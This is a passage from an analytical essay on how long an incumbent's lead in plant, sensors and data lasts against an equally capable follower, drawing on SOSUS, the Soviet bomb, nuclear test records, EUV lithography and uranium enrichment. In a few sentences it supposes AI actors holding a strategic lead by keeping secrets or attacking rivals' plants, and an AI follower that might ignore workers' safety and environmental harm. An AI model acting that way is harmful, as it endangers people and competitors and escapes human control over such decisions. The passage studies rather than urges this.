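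The companies also differ in their software, maps and attitude to risk, so this isn't a clean test of quantity against quality. Musk has admitted that the computer in about four million of Tesla's older cars can't support driverless operation, so a large part of the fleet can collect data but never use the finished product. Still, the comparison shows that a company can have far more easily collected data without performing better, and that a smaller amount of the right data can be enough.

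A follower can also collect driving data quickly once its cars work. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla's driverless total rose from 380,000 miles to a million in six weeks. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million.

Even proving that a car is safe doesn't have to take long if the fleet is large. If a fleet drives n miles without a serious crash, its true rate of serious crashes is below about 3/n per mile with 95 percent confidence. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a follower would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better. At 200 miles a day each, 100 cars would take about two years and 10,000 cars about a week, although a week of driving would test the cars only in that week's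 weather.

### Listening for submarines

Some sensor networks are valuable mainly for what they detect now. In the early 1950s the US Navy began laying lines of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed and cabling them to stations on shore. It installed the first full-size line off the Bahamas in 1952 and had stations on both American coasts by the late 1950s. The network, SOSUS, picked up the low hum of submarine machinery, which travels for hundreds of miles in deep water.

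A recording of where a submarine was last year doesn't reveal where it is today, so old recordings are much less valuable than current sensor coverage. They still help an operator identify a passing submarine, because each one has a recognisable sound. But a refit changes that sound, and a new submarine won't be in the recordings.

Suppose an incumbent has four lines of hydrophones across a strait, a follower has one, and each line has an independent 50 percent chance of detecting a submarine that crosses it. The incumbent detects 94 percent of submarines and the follower 50 percent. The incumbent keeps this advantage until the follower can lay three more lines, however well the follower analyses its single line's recordings.

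The follower might do better to evade the network than to copy it. Sound that spreads in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so if a submarine emits a hundredth of the noise, hydrophones can detect it only a tenth as far away, and covering the same area takes about 100 times as many hydrophones. The Soviet Union did this. It learned how easily its submarines could be detected partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold it secrets from the late 1960s, and by the 1980s its newest submarines were much quieter. SOSUS had worked well for roughly 20 years by then. A follower that could design submarines as well as the incumbent, and didn't need a spy to learn of the problem, might need far less time, though it would still have to build the quieter submarines.

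An opponent can also attack such a network. Its cables lie in known places for decades, fishing boats sometimes break them by accident, and the shore stations can't move. A repair ship can usually fix a broken cable within weeks in peacetime, but it can't work while under attack.

A rival network requires little secret knowledge because hydrophones and seabed cables are old technology, and China has been installing its own in the South China Sea. Access to suitable coastal sites is harder to get. To reach the Atlantic, Soviet submarines from the northern ports had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had allies who let it bring cables ashore. The Soviet Union had no comparable sites near American ports. A more intelligent follower would still face the same geography, although it could use ships or drifting drones that tow their hydrophones.

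Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, makes the point more generally in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Lavelle expects laboratories, test ranges and global networks for collecting combat data to become the scarce assets once intelligence is abundant, and warns that if the United States waits until then to connect its forces by satellite, a better-prepared competitor will have a key advantage for a critical period. The essay doesn't estimate how long that period would be. It might be months for equipment that a follower can buy and install where it likes. The Navy's own pace suggests several years for a network the size of SOSUS, though faster cable-laying could shorten that.

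### What parity leaves in place

If an incumbent and a follower have equal intelligence and equal sensors, the incumbent's advantage in knowing ordinary conditions should mostly disappear within a few years, and its advantage in knowing slow trends within about ten. Only events that don't recur would give it a permanent lead, and a two-year record is unlikely to contain many of those. If a kind of flood happens once in 50 years at a site, the chance that the incumbent's instruments recorded one in two years is about 4 percent. They probably recorded any kind that happens every year, but the follower's instruments will soon record it too.

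An incumbent that monitors many places has better odds. With instruments on 1,000 rivers, it would expect to have recorded about 40 such floods. But a follower that instruments 1,000 rivers can expect to record about 40 more in the next two years, so it is again two years behind unless the incumbent learned something from the first 40 that the follower can't learn from the next 40.

An advantage in position can last longer than any of these other advantages. If the incumbent holds the only good landing sites along a strait, or can destroy whatever the follower installs there, it alone can monitor the strait for as long as it can defend its position. A follower with an equally good mind would then have to find another way to observe the strait, or make its own movements harder to detect.

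## Historical cases in which rivals knew the science but lacked the plant or the data

In 1945 the Soviet Union had good physicists and copies of American secrets, but it lacked the atomic bombs and bomb factories that the United States had. China is in a similar position today with the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. States that have carried out few nuclear tests don't have the records that the United States and Russia hold. European countries once had to compete with an American uranium industry far larger than their own.

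In all four cases the follower's scientists were comparable to the incumbent's and knew much of what they needed, so most of the remaining gap was physical. But human rivals have never been equal in every respect. The Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people and much of its industry in World War II, and China's toolmakers have less experienced suppliers than ASML. Handicaps like these make a lead longer than it would be between equal rivals. The incumbents also leaked secrets and never attacked their rivals' plants, so an AI incumbent that kept its secrets or attacked its rivals' plants could hold its lead longer than they did.

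### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

Soviet physics was strong before the war. The historian David Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that most of the Soviet bomb project's key scientists came from Leningrad. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and Yuli Khariton, who led the weapons work, had belonged to the same institute there.

Spies supplied much of what these scientists had not worked out. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on American production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium in September 1945. A month later Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb. The US government had published a general account of the Manhattan Project that August.

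Even with this help, the Soviet project took about 32 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first explosion, almost exactly as long as the American one.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years 1 month |
| Start of first large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 9 months |
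| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Soviet teams took 16 months to gather the materials for an experimental reactor and start it, and another 18 to build a production reactor. They spent the last 14 months getting that reactor to work properly, making enough plutonium and preparing the test. Gaps in their knowledge of physics don't seem to have been the main cause of delay in any of these periods.

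The Soviet project had gained about four months on the American schedule by the time its production reactor started, but then lost them. The Nuclear Museum dates the reactor's satisfactory operation to the autumn of 1948. Holloway, in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by Arkadii Kruglov, mentions start-up problems at both the reactor and the uranium enrichment plant. The history blog Weapons and Warfare attributes an 18-month delay in the bomb test to the reactor. That figure must include delays in building the reactor, because the test came only 14 months after it started.

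The earlier obstacle was uranium, which the Soviet Union had mined little of by 1945. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Soviet supply back to a radium mine in Central Asia. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union asked to buy uranium oxide from the United States during the war, and the United States sold it token amounts, mainly to find out what it was doing. Meanwhile, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was trying to secure nearly all the world's known uranium for the United States and Britain.

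The Soviet Union partly overcame this by seizing what it needed. In 1945 its search teams found about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, which by Soviet accounts saved at least a year. They also recruited or took people who knew how to process it. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* cites a British report from June 1945 that Nicolaus Riehl of the Auer Company had left for the Soviet Union with six others who had worked with him on making uranium metal. If one find of material saved a year, the shortage of uranium probably accounted for a large part of the four-year lag. The dates also support Kokotajlo's view that a rival that spies still has to do the work of building.

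Holloway reports Kruglov's finding that the Soviet Union's rush damaged the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health and safety. A model that counts only the financial cost of haste leaves out these harms. An AI follower with robots could avoid some of them, or might ignore them.

Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years, partly because he thought it lacked good ore. The Soviets mined poorer ore at home and in Eastern Europe instead. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet test. An incumbent that relied on such estimates could misjudge how long it had to act.

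The first Soviet bomb, tested four years after the first American one, copied the American design because this was the safest way to avoid failure. Soviet scientists already had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951. Catching up in numbers took much longer. In 1950 the United States had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union about five, and the Soviet stockpile did not become the larger one until the late 1970s, nearly 30 years after the first Soviet test.

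### Nuclear test records after testing stopped

By the end of 1996, the five oldest nuclear powers had all stopped exploding nuclear weapons, after conducting very different numbers of tests. Explosions set off together are usually counted as one test.

| State | Tests | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 to 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949 to 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 to 1996 |
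| Britain | 45, including 24 held jointly with the United States | 1952 to 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 to 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 to 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1974 to 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 |

The halt in nuclear testing froze the ratios between countries' test totals, which would have shrunk if they had all kept testing at equal rates. By 1996 the United States had conducted 23 times as many tests as China, and that ratio can't change until one of them tests again. A ban on a type of physical experiment might therefore seem even-handed while preserving an incumbent's lead in data for as long as the ban lasts.

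The old test results still matter because weapons age and engineers have to replace parts. Without full tests, the laboratories use computer simulations to judge whether an aged or altered weapon would still work. They check the simulations against past explosions and add new data from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion or, like laser fusion experiments, study one part of the process.

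In a related argument, DeBardeleben says the American weapons laboratories should keep an advantage even if excellent reasoning becomes available to everyone, because they hold classified data, models and technical records that nobody could put together elsewhere. DeBardeleben adds that records made for one programme can test claims from another, and that a small, well-documented archive can be more useful than a large, poorly documented one.

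Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has been digitising thousands of decaying films of the 210 American atmospheric nuclear tests. When its physicists measured the fireballs again with modern methods, they found that some of the published figures were wrong by 20 or 30 percent. A more capable analyst can therefore get new information from an old archive, but only if the films survive and the analyst has them.

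The United States also lost some of its own manufacturing knowledge. In the 2000s it needed to make more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last produced in the 1980s. Officials had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who understood it had left. Engineers rebuilt the production line but got poor results until they discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that the modern one removed. Even an AI incumbent with much better records could miss a detail like this.

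States with few nuclear tests can compensate in several ways. They can build simpler weapons, since most states' first tests succeeded and the type of bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never had a full test. They can also keep to designs they have already tested and leave larger margins for error, which makes the weapons somewhat heavier and less efficient. Britain has shared data with the United States under a 1958 agreement. France carried out a last series of six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect data for its simulations.

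China developed its arsenal, an estimated 600 warheads by 2025, with 45 nuclear tests. The United States ran 1,030 and can probably refine and assess its weapons with more confidence, but China can still deter an attack. If an AI follower likewise needed only 45 results to an incumbent's 1,030, the additional results would give the incumbent little protection.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

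China is still trying to make the most advanced chip-printing machines. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer circuits than the older deep ultraviolet light. Each machine costs around $250 million and weighs about 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It makes the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to produce.

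ASML started its EUV programme in 1997. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by the company, the first prototypes went to research centres in 2006, and one of them produced test chips in 2008. Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010, and the first phones with chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who began the programme, had predicted volume production by 2006. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the research cost at more than €6 billion over 17 years.

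Much of the delay came from the light source. ASML needed 250 watts from it to process 125 silicon wafers an hour, the speed at which its customers could afford to use the machine, and its engineers had many setbacks before they reached that power. A follower could avoid some of these setbacks. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, give the example of liquid xenon, which ASML tried as a fuel before it turned to tin.

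Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, using parts salvaged from older ones or bought second-hand. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made working chips. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that it still had not made any by August 2026.

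In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source that it says contains 90 percent Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that mass production is three to five years away. If wafer output rose in proportion to power, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour. ASML's *Our business strategy* reports that the company demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025.

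Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist in Seoul, said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China could be publicising prototypes partly to get export restrictions lifted. He said China had claimed to have a DUV machine a few years ago, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

#### How far behind China is

Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, but Hofman says the company only began building one that year and shipped it in 2006. Low and colleagues compare the Shenzhen machine to the prototypes ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, which puts China 17 to 19 years behind. Analysts at the bank UBS place Chinese lithography at about ASML's 2004 stage, or 22 years behind, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

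Low and colleagues estimate when China will catch up with ASML's position in 2020, when the Taiwanese company TSMC was using EUV to mass-produce chips of the 5-nanometre generation. ASML took 12 to 14 years to get there from its early prototypes, and adding this to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. A second estimate uses the 23 years from the start of commercial development in 1997 to 2020, which gives 2038 if China's effort began in 2015 and 2044 if it began in 2021.

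These figures are baselines that assume the follower moves at the leader's pace. China seems to have completed the early stages faster. Reuters reports that its prototype came out of a six-year initiative, while ASML took nine years to ship its first prototypes. If the remaining stages also took two-thirds as long, China would reach mass production in 2033 or 2034. Those stages may go more slowly, however, because salvaged ASML parts, which helped a great deal with a single prototype, can't supply a production line.

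The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even working chips would only roughly match what ASML's prototype did in 2008, 11 years before the first commercial product.

#### Machines, suppliers and skill

Some of the machinery is easy to obtain. Banks auction old chipmaking equipment, and intermediary companies hide who is buying. Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Its engineers can take these machines apart, and its manufacturers can use them to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by exposing each layer several times. TSMC reached that generation in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips.

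The suppliers are harder to replace. A subsidiary of the German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors. ASML owns almost a quarter of the subsidiary, which works on EUV with no other company. ASML also bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, and its contracts forbid core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. Reuters' sources blame the prototype's shortcomings largely on the lack of optics like Zeiss's. China is also weak in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Even in photoresists for older DUV processes, Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for some types.

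An equally intelligent follower could design its own mirrors, but if it needed five sets, each correcting the errors of the last and taking six months to make, the work would still take two and a half years. Low and colleagues leave open how far China could develop the parts at the same time, which would affect their forecast considerably.

Much of the remaining difficulty is tacit skill, which people have but haven't written down. Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML employees. China offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). About 100 recent graduates now take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera over each desk records their work. An AI follower could learn from such recordings, so this obstacle should shrink the most at parity.

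Toolmakers also need chipmakers to run their machines and report what goes wrong. According to Benschop, customers needed one or two generations of chips to learn to use EUV fully. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for its development. Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them, which has denied domestic toolmakers the same feedback.

That may be changing for the older technology. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing advanced DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's, but leading Chinese chipmakers are due to receive them. James compares the five planned for 2026 with about 130 a year at ASML. An AI follower that owned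 a chip plant could order it to use inferior machines from the start and would lose only some output.

AI could also speed up the work. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and Low and colleagues expect better simulations and automated laboratories to get more out of each experiment, though they consider the size of this effect a major uncertainty. ASML can use the same tools, and it is still improving its machines. DIGITIMES reported in September 2026 that a customer had used ASML's next generation of EUV machines for a high-volume logic chip for the first time.

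China could develop a different light source from ASML's. Researchers at Tsinghua University are in the early stages of work on one based on a particle accelerator. If it worked well, part of ASML's experience with generating light from tin droplets would lose its value.

### Uranium enrichment by a different route

The American uranium industry lost its advantage in this way. Most nuclear reactors need uranium with more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural ore contains. The United States enriched it by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. It opened its first large plant in Tennessee in 1945 and added sites in Kentucky and Ohio in the 1950s. Until the early 1970s, these plants supplied nearly all the enrichment for power reactors outside the communist countries.

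France and its partners responded by building a diffusion plant of their own. It opened in 1979 and used most of the electricity from four nuclear reactors built beside it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges instead, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas at high speed. Their joint company, Urenco, was producing commercially by the late 1970s.

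The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but abandoned them during the war. Soviet engineers, working with captured German and Austrian specialists, made them practical in the 1950s. One of the Austrians, Gernot Zippe, then returned to the West and continued the work. The American failure reflected the machines and materials of the early 1940s, so a follower that took it as evidence that centrifuges could not work would have ruled out the better method.

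The main difference was electricity. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for each standard unit of enrichment, and centrifuges use about 50. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each unit costs $120 with diffusion and $2.50 with centrifuges. Once a rival can build and run a new plant for less than $120 a unit, the old diffusion plant can't compete even if its owner got it for nothing. Centrifuges also let a follower start small. Urenco could add machines in batches as orders came in, whereas a diffusion plant had to be enormous to be economical.

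Even so, the old plants lost their value slowly, because their construction costs had long since been recovered and power was cheap. The Ohio plant stopped enriching uranium in 2001 and the Kentucky plant in 2013, and their operator filed for bankruptcy in 2014. By then, Urenco owned the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. France paid for both technologies, closing its diffusion plant in 2012 and replacing it with centrifuges.

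The United States had seen the danger and spent billions of dollars on a centrifuge plant in Ohio, but in 1985 it cancelled the plant in favour of a laser method that was never used commercially. An AI incumbent would probably choose better, and it could use the income from its old plants to pay for new ones. The follower still gains, as Canon did against Xerox, because it never has to match the old assets. This can eliminate a very large proportional lead even if the incumbent switches to the new method on the same day.

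### The four leads compared

The leads are measured differently because no single unit fits a bomb, an archive and an industry. The EUV gap hasn't closed, so the figure for it may turn out to be too short or too long.

| Case | Length of the lead | What shortened it | Whether the follower repeated the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 4 years to the first test, nearly 30 in numbers of warheads | Espionage, seized uranium, German specialists | Mostly repeated them |
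| Nuclear test records, United States and China | 985 tests, fixed while neither side tests | China needed far fewer results for a working deterrent | Avoided most of them |
| EUV lithography | 17 to 22 years so far | Former ASML engineers, salvaged parts, known dead ends | Is mostly repeating them |
| Uranium enrichment | About 30 years of large-scale production | A process that needs about a fiftieth of the electricity | Urenco avoided them, and France repeated them |
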